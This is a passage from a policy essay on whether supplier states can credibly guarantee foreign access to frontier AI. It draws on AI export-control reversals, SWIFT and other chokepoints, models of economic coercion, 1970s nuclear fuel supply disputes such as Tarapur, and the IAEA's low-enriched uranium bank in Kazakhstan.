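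On 13 May, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", and that a replacement would follow. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) noted that the bureau did not say when the new rule would come or what it would contain. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for trusted countries and called the previous administration's AI policies ill-conceived, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

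Malaysia was not one of the 18 exempt allies, so in January 2025 a company planning a large data centre there would have had to allow for a national cap on chips. In May the cap was dropped before it took effect, and the company could not have known what would replace it. Its terms had changed twice in four months, and many large data centres take far longer than that to plan and build.

The rule was an ordinary regulation. Its rescission broke no promise of access and was good news for most of the capped countries. But the rescission shows how little protection a guarantee would have if it existed only as a regulation or a licensing policy. Both administrations may have sincerely believed their own policy was best for the United States and its partners. A treaty would probably take longer to undo, though a later government could still leave it.

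### When is reputation enough?

One objection is that most trade works without buyers fearing they will be cut off. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that businesses rely mainly on informal understandings and very rarely on legal penalties, because a firm that cheats loses future customers. The United States sells aircraft, software and weapons to dozens of countries, and it would lose some of that trade if buyers came to see it as unreliable.

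The objection is right about a lot of trade, as the provider's calculation shows. If a state cheats one recipient and loses only that recipient's business, *R* is 2 and the future business is worth 18 at a *d* of 0.9. If nine similar customers also leave, the state loses ten times as much, so it has reason to keep its promise even when breaking it would gain up to 180.

But the other customers have to act together. Medieval rulers struggled to make foreign merchants trust their promises of safety, because a ruler who robbed one merchant could do without his trade. Merchant guilds helped because they could organise a boycott. adambrown.info's *Greif, Milgrom, and Weingast, Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* summarises a theory that rulers encouraged the guilds so that the rulers' own promises would be believed. Trade grew after the guilds formed, which counts against the rival explanation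 that they were cartels, since a cartel would have reduced trade. Recipients of AI have no comparable organisation, and many could not sustain a boycott without another source of good models or something the provider needed.

Customers also have to agree that the provider has cheated. The order of June 2026 affected every ally, yet people still disagree about whether it was a reasonable response to a safety problem. A provider state that can plausibly blame a security flaw will damage its reputation less than one that openly uses a cut-off to win a trade dispute. This also hurts honest providers, because a recipient can't easily tell a real safety recall from a pretext.

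The company's reputation is also separate from the government's. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving its foreign customers in June, but it could not lawfully do so without a licence. Its good reputation with customers therefore did not protect them from the Commerce Department, which does not depend on subscription revenue.

A provider's concern for its reputation is probably enough to protect access to office assistants, translation tools and older models. Several companies sell these, customers can switch, and governments seldom have much to gain by withholding them. Reputation is much weaker protection for the newest models during a war or a security scare, when the provider state has the most to gain from keeping them to itself and other customers may think it has a good excuse.

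## When do supplier states turn dependence into pressure?

A government can stop its companies from trading with another country, or threaten to. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that this power gives it influence over the other country, and that the influence is greater the harder it is for that country to replace the lost trade. A stoppage hurts both sides, so the difference between their losses matters. If a small country gets nearly all its AI from American companies but accounts for 1 percent of their sales, a stoppage would hurt the country far more than the companies. Economists ignored the book for decades, as Barry Eichengreen recounts, but research on economic coercion now builds on it.

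Hirschman advised small countries against trading too much with any one great power. He also designed an index of concentration, which adds up the squares of the partners' shares. A state that buys 80 percent of its AI from one country and 10 percent from each of two others scores 0.66 (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). If it bought equal shares from four countries, it would score 0.25. The index must count shares by country rather than by company, because the US government can order Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stop service at the same time. A ministry that divides its work among these three companies is safer if one of them fails, but its score is still 1, the maximum.

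Liu and Yang (2025) found in *International Power* that countries expecting disputes adjust their trade to build up power. *When global trade is about more than money* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports that, by their measure, China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. This is surprising given how often Washington uses sanctions. It may be partly because American leverage comes less from what the country sells than from the networks its companies run.

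### How control of a hub becomes leverage

Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* that a state can put pressure even on countries that trade little with it. If most of the world's payments or data pass through a few hubs, a state that controls those hubs can disrupt a country's dealings with everyone else. Weaponized interdependence is their term for using this control to watch or exclude others.

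Networks concentrate around a few hubs for ordinary commercial reasons. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has many connections. Services such as payment messaging become more useful as more people join, and the companies at the centre learn from the traffic they handle. Once a hub is established, leaving makes little sense for a user unless many others leave too. The businesses that built the hubs wanted efficiency and profit, but they also gave governments something to control. Most hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States, whose companies led innovation while the networks were growing.

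Farrell and Newman distinguish two uses of a hub. The *panopticon effect* is the ability to collect information that passes through it. The *chokepoint effect* is the ability to keep others from using it. To use a hub in either way, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it, as well as laws and agencies that can compel its operators. If several states share jurisdiction, they may have to act together. A market with many sellers and no hub, such as oil, offers much less leverage.

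The internet shows why domestic institutions matter. American agencies collected enormous amounts of foreign data from American technology companies, but Farrell and Newman judged in 2019 that Washington lacked the institutions to make those companies cut off other countries. Successive administrations had also believed that an open internet served American interests. The legal obstacle was smaller than it looked. GitHub and Adobe cut off users that same year because of sanctions, and in June 2026 a single letter led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. A gap in the provider state's legal powers is therefore little reassurance to a recipient.

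### SWIFT and the Iranian banks

Banks use SWIFT, a cooperative with headquarters near Brussels, to send each other payment instructions. In the early 1970s the New York bank that later became Citibank was developing its own messaging system. Competitors in Europe and America feared having to depend on it, so they set up SWIFT in 1973. It carried its first message in 1977, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

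In 1992 SWIFT refused to give its records to an international body that fights money laundering. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records, and SWIFT complied. The subpoenas were hard to resist because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorist money. Some European politicians later objected, but the dominant groups in EU politics quietly accepted the arrangement as long as the US shared what it found.

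In January 2012 an American campaign group accused SWIFT of helping Iran finance its nuclear programme. On 2 February a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself, and in March the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks. As many as 30 banks lost their connection, and Iran's central bank was among the institutions locked out. Iran's foreign minister later made ending the ban a top priority in the nuclear talks, and the 2015 agreement included it. But Iran was also under an oil embargo and many other sanctions, so it is hard to say how much the SWIFT ban contributed to the agreement.

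Farrell and Newman doubt that either the United States or the EU could easily have imposed the SWIFT restrictions on Iran alone. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement and threatened to restore the restrictions, while the EU resisted. SWIFT delisted important Iranian institutions anyway, though it said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. A state can apparently control a hub outside its territory if the hub's operators can't withstand American-style penalties or the loss of that state's market. A European company offering AI services on American chips could be in the same position.

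### Which states hold the chokepoints in AI?

Fishman argues in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that a country needs a near monopoly, not just a market lead, to control a chokepoint. Some layers of the AI supply chain are much closer to being monopolies than others.

| Layer | Where control lies | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the AI chip market |
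| Chip manufacture | Taiwan, with American legal reach | TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips |
| Chip-printing machines | Netherlands | One company makes the most advanced type |
| Rare-earth refining | China | About 90 percent of world output |
| Cloud | Mostly United States | A few large companies |
| Frontier models | Mostly United States | Several companies, plus Chinese open-weight rivals |

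Chip design meets both of Farrell and Newman's conditions, because the main company is American and the Commerce Department already has a licensing system. In manufacturing, Taiwan has jurisdiction over TSMC's factories on the island, but American export rules also cover some chips made abroad with American technology. Taiwan also relies on the United States for its defence, so it would probably not use that jurisdiction to pressure other countries against Washington's wishes.

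The Dutch monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines is more complete than Nvidia's hold on its market, but it affects AI users less directly. A ban on new machines reduces chip output only after some years, and it directly affects only countries that make chips. The Netherlands has kept these machines from China, partly because Washington lobbied for it, an example of the joint action that Farrell and Newman expect when different states control different hubs.

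China applied pressure of its own in 2025 by halting exports of rare-earth magnets in response to American tariffs. It makes around 90 percent of these magnets, according to the asset manager Evli's *Mutually assured recession*. Ford had to close a Chicago plant temporarily that May. A truce followed, and China regained access to American chip-design software that summer. The export halt probably helped China, but tariffs had also reached 145 percent and were hurting both economies.

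Cloud services and models differ from chips because the provider keeps operating them. A foreign ministry that uses an American model through an API sends its questions to machines that American authorities may be able to search. Farrell and Newman describe the PRISM surveillance programme, under which the US government could compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. A guarantee of continued access would not protect the ministry from such surveillance. The surveillance may even give the provider state a reason to keep its promise, since cutting the customer off would end a source of information.

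Models are a strong chokepoint only where no open-weight model, including Chinese ones, can do the job. The American advantage therefore depends on how far the leading companies stay ahead of models that anyone can download.

The restrictions of June 2026 showed that Washington could cut off access to AI models, but it apparently asked its allies for nothing in return for restoring it. The restrictions were therefore a refusal to supply rather than an attempt at coercion. In the dispute over chip-design software and minerals, governments much more clearly traded access for concessions.

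### Why dependent states pull away in advance

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a world with one dominant state and many others. In its main example, the dominant state supplies a financial service that works better the more countries use it, and each country also has a home alternative. First, every government sets taxes and subsidies that steer its companies towards one service or the other. The dominant state then demands a payment or concession from each foreign company and threatens to cut off any that refuse. A government can't change its policy after the threat, because a new financial system takes too long to build. A frontier AI programme probably does too.

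Let *V* be a company's profit with the dominant state's service and *V*₀ its profit without it. The company will accept a demand of *T* if

*V* − *T* ≥ *V*₀.

The dominant state demands the whole difference, *V* − *V*₀, and leaves the company with *V*₀. The country gains nothing from the better service and may lose, because the home alternative becomes less productive as fewer people use it, which lowers *V*₀. In the simplest version of the model, each government therefore subsidises its home alternative and bans the foreign one completely. The more general version predicts only a tendency in this direction.

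This retreat harms both sides, because the dependent countries use a worse service and the dominant state loses customers and influence. When one country leaves, the shared service also becomes less useful to the rest, which gives them another reason to leave. AI may have a weaker version of this effect, since fewer customers means less money for the next training run.

In the previous section's example, access to foreign AI was worth 10 to a state, and its own programme was worth 6. Suppose the programme would shrink to 3 if the state came to rely on that access. A provider that takes everything it can would then leave the state with 3, so the state does better to stay out and keep 6, and the provider gets nothing. If the provider could bind itself to take no more than 20 percent of the value of access, the state would join and keep 8, and the provider would get 2.

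A dominant state can thus gain from rules that restrict only itself. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organisations such as the World Trade Organization can serve this purpose, but they assume that the commitment holds. In the example, the provider could take 7 instead of 2 once the state's own programme had shrunk, and the state would not have joined if the provider could ignore the rule at that point. A provider state in the model therefore has a strong reason to want a credible guarantee, but the model doesn't include a way to make one.

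A government's caution may also fail to protect it if a supplier state pressures its companies. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* that companies give less weight than their government does to how giving in will affect the whole economy. Under the American chip rule of November 2026, a Malaysian data centre operator might drop a Chinese customer to protect its chip supply. That could be sensible for the operator even if it left Malaysia more dependent on the United States.

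### How much does a small alternative help?

Leverage grows very quickly as a supplier approaches a monopoly. Suppose a dominant state withholds a share *s* of a country's foreign supply of something. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, the effective cost of foreign supply rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(1/(*e* − 1)),

where *e* measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers. They use a value of 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and 6 for other goods and services. The formula then gives these increases:

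| Share withheld | Financial services | Other goods and services |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 7.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 47 times | 1.8 times |

When the dominant state's share of finance falls from 90 to 80 percent, the factor falls by more than half. The United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90 percent of a country's imported financial services, so a country could gain a lot of security by moving a small part of its spending to another supplier, while keeping most of the benefits of trade.

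The calculation has no separate figure for AI. Translation tools might behave like ordinary goods and the strongest cybersecurity models more like finance, but that is a guess. The calculation also assumes that the remaining suppliers can serve a new customer at the same price. This is reasonable if one small country loses access, but it would fail if every foreign customer lost access on the same day, as in June 2026, or if the other suppliers had no spare chips.

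### Do chokepoints wear out with use?

Critics of economic coercion say it pushes its targets to do without the supplier. Farrell and Newman accept much of this. Britain's control of undersea telegraph cables in the early twentieth century led Germany to develop wireless. In 2018 an American ban on supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. After Western governments threatened to exclude Russia from SWIFT over Ukraine, Moscow took an interest in alternative payment systems.

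Farrell and Newman think allies could damage American leverage more than rivals could, because European countries already control some hubs and could more credibly build others. They take this point from the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who argued that allies might leave if Washington abused its position. Orders that hit allies along with everyone else, like the one in June 2026, are therefore the most likely to weaken the chokepoint they use.

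Threats can also fail while the chokepoint is intact. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines its subject as a condition that gives a state a bargaining advantage. That advantage may still be too small to change the other side's policy. Older evidence also suggests that sanctions often fail. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) re-examined 40 cases that earlier researchers had counted as successes and accepted only five. But most of those sanctions did not use a global hub, and a list of sanctions leaves out threats that worked without being carried out.

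The available figures suggest that substitutes gain market share slowly. Nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions still involve the dollar, by Fishman's figures, despite years of American financial sanctions. Nvidia still has 85 percent of the AI chip market after several years of export controls. But these worldwide shares could hide a loss of leverage over particular countries, since a target needs only enough supply for itself. Even a small alternative can make a threat much weaker, as the calculation for finance shows.

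For a recipient, the speed at which a supplier loses leverage by using coercion matters as much as the amount it loses. A country may need years to build a substitute, so the supplier's loss comes too late to deter all coercion, especially by officials who expect to have left office by then.

Farrell and Newman argue in *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025) that other countries have begun to use economic dependence against the United States, as it did against them. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell points to a June 2025 speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths. This partly agrees with the critics' view that American power has limits, but here the limits come from a rival's own chokepoints. The United States and China may restrain each other, as they did in the 2025 truce. A smaller state without such leverage lacks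 that protection and could lose AI supplies in a dispute between them.

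## Why did buyers of nuclear fuel lose trust in their suppliers?

In the early 1970s the United States had more complete control over the supply of nuclear fuel than it has over any part of AI today. It was the only country that enriched uranium for foreign power stations on a large scale, and it used this position to discourage its customers from making nuclear weapons. Between then and 1980, the United States and Canada repeatedly stopped or delayed supplies or changed the terms. By November 1980 GAO, Congress's audit office, considered the American approach outdated because buyers could go elsewhere (*Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy*, 1980).

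Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily and releases energy. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, so the uranium must first be *enriched*, which means raising its share of uranium-235. Weapons usually need 90 percent or more. Yudin (2010) explains in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that the same equipment can produce both, so a country that can make its own reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which can be used in weapons once a *reprocessing* plant has separated it from the rest of the used fuel. Supplier states therefore preferred to sell fuel, with conditions on its use, than to have their customers build enrichment or reprocessing plants.

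### The American halt of 1974

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the three American enrichment plants, used to let customers sign a contract about a year before delivery. In May 1973 it began requiring eight years' notice and a commitment of at least ten years. A customer that withdrew had to pay a termination charge, while the AEC could in some circumstances end the contract at no cost to itself. Customers who wanted first deliveries between July 1978 and June 1982 had to sign by 30 June 1974, according to a 1975 review by the General Accounting Office.

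The oil crisis then made nuclear power much more attractive. At the end of May 1974 the AEC expected Western European orders for only seven reactors, but by the deadline it had 33 requests. It could supply fuel for power stations with a total output of 290,000 megawatts, or 320,000 if it ran its plants differently. It had already signed contracts for 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000, which together exceeded the higher limit by 44,000. The AEC stopped signing contracts on 9 June.

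The AEC resumed contracting on 6 August, giving firm contracts to all 15 American applicants and 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The other 45 got conditional contracts, which would take effect only if regulators approved recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. President Nixon promised the same day that the United States would supply these customers either way, but he resigned that week. The AEC took no further long-term orders. It expected private companies to build the next enrichment plant, but none had firmly committed to it. The order books stayed closed for five years, according to a document in the files of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator.

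Nobody with a signed contract lost fuel in 1974. But the cooperation agreements promised foreign countries "equitable access", and American officials had told them this meant first come, first served. Under that rule, Japan would have received 25 firm contracts and Western Europe one. The AEC thought this unfair and moved five of Japan's contracts to France, West Germany and Spain. It moved a sixth to Puerto Rico so that no American utility had to accept a conditional contract. During the suspension, it also signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran because Nixon had promised them.

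Each of these exceptions could be defended, but a foreign utility could see that its place in the queue depended on American politics. Computing power can also run short, so a guarantee of AI access would need to specify in advance who gets priority in a shortage.

### Canada's suspension and the American law of 1978

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The reactor probably used American heavy water, a form of water that helps such reactors run on natural uranium. Both suppliers had understood that India would use their goods only for peaceful purposes. India said it had done so because the explosion was "peaceful".

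Canada then demanded stricter *safeguards*, the inspections and record-keeping meant to show that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. In December 1976 it stopped uranium deliveries to Europe until its customers agreed. According to *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord*, this soon caused difficulties for West Germany, which had to send the uranium to the Soviet Union for enrichment by a fixed date. West Germany could not settle the matter alone, because uranium moved freely within the European Community and Canada therefore wanted an agreement with all the members. But France, which had nuclear weapons, refused international inspections.

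Japan also lost its Canadian supplies. Shipments to Japan and the European Community could resume only after Canada and the United States reached an agreement in November 1977, as NZPA-Reuter's *Canadian uranium exports to resume* reported. The Community accepted the stricter terms in an exchange of letters on 16 January 1978, reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Communities' *Amendment to the Agreement of 6 October 1959* (1978). Japan signed a similar protocol that August.

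West Germany and Japan lost deliveries because India had tested a bomb. Neither country had tested one, and both had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. American allies similarly lost access to Fable in June 2026 through no fault of their own. Canada had a good reason to want better inspections, but stopping deliveries to get them was a form of hold-up.

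The US Congress went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on 10 March 1978. Until then, a buyer could usually import American fuel if it accepted inspections of that fuel and the reactor using it. The Act required *full-scope safeguards*, meaning international inspection of all the buyer's peaceful nuclear activities, including plants it had built without foreign help. The requirement also applied to existing customers, after a grace period of up to two years.

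The same law made it American policy to ensure enough fuel for countries with effective non-proliferation policies, according to GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981). But even close allies felt threatened. The Act gave the European Community a month to agree to talks on new terms or face a possible embargo. The Community bought about half its enriched uranium for power stations from the United States, The Press (1978) reported. Eight of its nine members were willing to talk, but France objected on principle because the existing agreement ran until 1995.

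### Tarapur

The American company General Electric built the two reactors at India's Tarapur power station, which began commercial operation in October 1969. They were the only Indian power reactors that needed enriched uranium, and India did not produce any, as Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the lower house of parliament, the Lok Sabha (1978). Under a 1963 agreement, the United States would supply all of Tarapur's enriched uranium for 30 years. In return, India promised to use only American fuel there, to accept safeguards on it, not to use it for weapons, and not to reprocess it without American consent.

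The 1974 test did not use Tarapur's fuel. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told the U.S. Senate (1980) that India had met its obligations under the 1963 agreement. But Senator John Glenn, the main sponsor of the 1978 Act in the Senate, called the test a prime motivation for the law. India also had nuclear plants other than Tarapur that it would not open to inspectors.

Deliveries began to run late after the United States changed its export procedures in 1975. A 7.6-tonne shipment due in September 1977 was delayed while Congress debated the Act. In January 1978 Carter promised India's parliament in person that the fuel would come, and his administration recommended the licence later that month. But he did not control every step needed to keep that promise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency that licenses such exports, reportedly put off its decision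 in March.

Two shipments went out during the grace period. Exporters had applied for licences for two more, about 38 tons in total, and in May 1980 the NRC unanimously declined to issue them. Carter overruled the NRC on 19 June, as the Act allowed, and the exports could go ahead unless Congress objected within 60 days.

American officials disagreed about what their law required. The new condition covered any application filed after 10 September 1979, and earlier ones if the first export "would occur" on or after 10 March 1980. The exporter had filed both applications before the September date, but the fuel had not left by 10 March. The NRC's lawyers treated 10 March as a firm deadline. The State Department argued that "would occur" referred to the export date planned at the time of the application, and that India should not suffer for delays within the American government. It agreed with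 the NRC that the condition would apply to later applications.

India rejected the condition altogether. In April 1981, Foreign Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao said that the 1963 agreement had the force of a treaty and that the United States could not apply a later domestic law to it (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981). India also maintained that it would be free of its own promises if the United States stopped supplying fuel. The United States replied that it had to obey its existing laws.

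Both arguments could be right, each under a different body of law. American courts apply a later statute even if it conflicts with an earlier treaty, but under international law, a country generally can't use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. A later Congress could override an AI access treaty with the United States in domestic law in the same way.

India had some leverage. It held more than 200 tons of American fuel, and the used part contained over a tonne of plutonium. If the agreement lapsed, India might reprocess this fuel and perhaps remove it from inspection. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told the senators that the plutonium was a kind of hostage and that paying a blackmailer is usually a bad idea. Christopher wanted to keep the American veto over the used fuel. The Soviet Union had also offered to replace the United States as supplier, and its troops had just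 invaded Afghanistan. India's leverage probably helped keep the fuel coming for a while. An AI customer with only API access has no comparable leverage, though one with the model weights might.

Congress let the two exports go ahead, but by April 1981 only the first had arrived. India asked for a formal assurance of timely supplies. The Americans answered officially that the agreement made such an assurance unnecessary, but told India informally that further supplies would not come easily. In talks that month they suggested an "amicable termination" of the agreement. Rao, asked about the International Court of Justice, said India had no interest in going to court.

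In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply Tarapur's fuel instead. Members of India's upper house asked whether France had added new conditions, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). The first French shipment arrived in May 1983, and China and Russia supplied the plant in later decades. The United States changed its own rule for India in 2006, with a law that let the president exempt a cooperation agreement with India from several requirements of American nuclear law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

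Tarapur never had to close for lack of fuel, but the dispute did reduce its output. The State Department reported that the station had run below capacity to save fuel during the delays. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, thought India had enough fuel to last until early 1983. The shortage of spare parts, which French fuel could not fix, may have done more lasting harm. Business India (1993) blamed an American embargo on spares for a cut in each reactor's rated output from 210 to 160 megawatts.

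### Iran and Eurodif

Iran tried to secure its fuel by buying into a foreign plant. In the mid-1970s the Shah's government lent about $1 billion towards the French-led enrichment company Eurodif and took an indirect stake of about 10 percent, which entitled it to a share of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled most of the nuclear programme and stopped its payments. It later asked for enriched uranium, but France refused. The two countries settled their dispute over the money in 1991, and Iran remained a shareholder, but it never received any fuel.

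Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif as proof that their country must enrich its own uranium. Eurodif is a weaker example of a broken promise than Tarapur, because Iran had stopped paying and had no working power reactor to use the fuel. But it shows that a minority share in a plant in another country may do little to secure a buyer's supply.

Iran's American contracts were also uncertain. The two provisional contracts of June 1974 would lapse unless Iran and the United States signed a new cooperation agreement, because the existing one let Iran hold only about six kilograms of American enriched uranium at a time.

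### How buyers responded

European governments were already working on alternatives when the AEC stopped taking orders. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up an enrichment company called Urenco, and Eurodif was planning its plant in France. GAO found that in early 1974 many European utilities were reluctant to sign long contracts with the AEC because they hoped to buy from these companies. The June rush came partly from doubts about whether the European plants would be ready in time. By then turning customers away, the AEC gave them another reason to want those plants finished.

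The Soviet Union offered enrichment at slightly lower prices than the AEC and on more flexible terms. West Germany was using Soviet plants by 1977, although Soviet and American forces faced each other across its eastern border. It may have thought that buying from both rivals was safer than depending on its ally alone, or it may have wanted the lower price.

Some buyers stocked up on fuel. It stays usable for years, so a stockpile gives a country time to find another supplier. Japan paid the AEC $321 million for advance purchases in fiscal years 1973 and 1974. These purchases were largely complete before the halt, so they can't have been a reaction to it.

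Japan, West Germany and Iran discussed investing in the next American plant, a private project that would have cost nearly $3 billion, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*. Investors would have had no access to the secret technology. Many American utilities disliked the proposed terms, foreign customers did not want to commit first, and the consortium never built the plant.

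A few countries went further and sought the technology to enrich uranium themselves. Brazil agreed in 1975 to buy reactors and enrichment technology from West Germany. American companies had lost reactor orders in Brazil and Iran partly because the United States restricted exports of such technology, according to GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy*. Argentina, Pakistan and South Africa also developed enrichment.

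### How much of this was distrust?

Urenco and Eurodif both existed before June 1974, so broken assurances can't have been the original cause of European enrichment. European governments wanted a share of a growing industry and didn't want to depend on one seller, even a reliable one. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program*, a 1986 law-review article, suggests that foreign competition was perhaps inevitable but that American policy hastened it. That seems about right. The later interruptions gave European utilities more reason to stay with the new plants, even if these cost more.

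Customers also left because of prices and contract terms. An American official acknowledged in an NRC transcript that the long contracts of 1973 put most of the risk on the utilities. In 1978 the government introduced a more flexible contract that shared the risk. Demand was also falling, and the United States lost four German and Spanish contracts in the late 1970s after the customers cancelled or delayed the reactors. GAO found little evidence that the 1978 Act itself had reduced American exporters' sales, though foreign customers complained about the restrictions and delays.

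Some states wanted enrichment mainly for reasons other than fuel. Pakistan and South Africa used it to make nuclear weapons, which no fuel guarantee would have given them. Prestige was another motive, because mastering enrichment marked a country as technologically advanced. Argentina had little need for enrichment, since its power reactors then ran on natural uranium. Governments with such motives could still cite Tarapur or the closed order books in public, so official complaints about unreliable suppliers are poor evidence of why a programme began.

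Most of the countries whose fuel supplies were interrupted did not develop nuclear weapons. GAO's *Implementation and Impact of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978* (1981) reported that more countries had joined the NPT and that demand for enrichment and reprocessing technology was lower than expected. This was partly because reactor orders had dropped and partly because buyers could usually find another seller of similar fuel, as even India did.

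Better assurances would probably have mattered most to countries that wanted nuclear power but were undecided about enrichment. Brazil and Iran may have been among them, though both also had other motives. The 1978 Act required the president to negotiate international arrangements for meeting the world's fuel needs. Such proposals failed at the time, which Yudin attributes partly to Cold War tensions and the slowdown in nuclear power. Governments returned to the idea only in the 2000s.

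## Did nuclear fuel banks make supply promises credible?

Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, has kept a stock of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that can't buy it anywhere else. Russia, the United States and Britain run related schemes. These are probably the closest model for a guarantee of AI access, because they are meant to protect a customer from a supplier's government without giving the customer the technology. No country seems to have used any of them. Perhaps they have discouraged governments from cutting anyone off, perhaps the ordinary market already meets countries' needs, or perhaps they make no difference.

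### From failed talks to a dozen proposals

President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 that states contribute uranium to a bank run by an international agency. That agency, the IAEA, opened four years later without a bank. From 1980 to 1987, after supply interruptions in the 1970s, its Committee on Assurances of Supply looked for rules to make the nuclear fuel trade reliable. According to Yudin, talks in that period failed partly because governments could not agree on what a country had to promise to qualify for assured supply.

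Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, revived the idea in 2003. He was worried about the black market in enrichment technology, and about states that might build enrichment plants legally and then leave the NPT. He appointed a group of experts, who reported in February 2005. Their options ranged from better commercial contracts to guarantees and a fuel bank involving the IAEA, and finally to joint ownership of enrichment plants. Governments, companies and one charity then made twelve proposals between September 2005 and June 2007.

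Britain proposed that supplier governments promise in advance to let their companies export enrichment services to any customer that the IAEA found to be keeping its commitments. The plan was cheap because nobody had to store anything, but customers would still depend on those governments to keep their word.

Three proposals offered backup contracts. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, wanted enrichment companies to guarantee supply collectively. Six supplier states suggested that their suppliers substitute for one another, but only when the customer did not pursue enrichment itself. Japan wanted the IAEA to keep a register of spare capacity. Such schemes protect a customer from one hostile supplier, but not from several acting together.

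Two proposals involved setting uranium aside in advance. The United States offered a reserve under its own control, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, offered money for one that the IAEA would own. Two others offered a share in a plant. Russia invited partners into an enrichment company at Angarsk in Siberia, and Germany wanted a new plant on land that the IAEA would administer. The remaining four were plans for the whole nuclear industry, except the EU's, which was a list of criteria for judging the others.

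The IAEA saw most of these as layers of one system. A customer would use the market first, then the other suppliers' backup commitments, and a reserve only if both failed.

### How the bank in Kazakhstan works

In September 2006, NTI offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments added $100 million within two years. They took longer, and NTI extended its offer three times. Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان* lists about $49.5 million from the United States, $32 million from the EU, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. The IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors approved the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered a site in July 2011.

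The IAEA and Kazakhstan took nearly three and a half years to negotiate the host agreement. Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official, blames both sides' inexperience and the agency's own demands. Under the agreement, signed in August 2015, the IAEA owns the uranium and rents the storage building for one euro a year. The building stands beside the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, whose staff need the agency's permission to enter it except in an emergency. Kazakhstan guards the site, so the IAEA has to trust its host not to seize the stock. The agreement runs for ten years, but donors expected their money to last until 2036, so the bank also depends on Kazakhstan being willing to renew.

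Consent was a harder problem, because a state that exports uranium usually keeps a say over where it goes next. If the IAEA needed French permission to pass on French uranium, France could block supply to a customer it was in a dispute with. Some supplier states wanted this right, but the agency's staff refused, because a reserve that needs the supplier's permission offers no protection against the supplier. They insisted on buying only uranium that the IAEA could pass on under its own rules. A reserve of AI models would have the same problem if the provider could veto their release.

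The uranium arrived in October and December 2019, thirteen years after NTI's offer. The French company Orano supplied 32 cylinders and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom supplied 28, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (2019). A Russian plant had enriched Kazatomprom's share. Orano's cylinders travelled by truck, ship and train for more than four weeks (Jawerth, *Fully Stocked and Operational*). Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA made transit agreements with Russia and China, and Russia promised not to interfere with the cargo. A country that Russia had already cut off would have reason to doubt that promise.

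To get uranium from the bank, a country applies to the IAEA's director general, who decides whether it meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed. The IAEA lists five:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of enriched uranium to a nuclear power plant.
- The country cannot get any from the market, from another government or in any other way.
- The IAEA's latest inspection report found that the country had not diverted declared nuclear material.
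- The Board is not considering any issue about inspections in that country.
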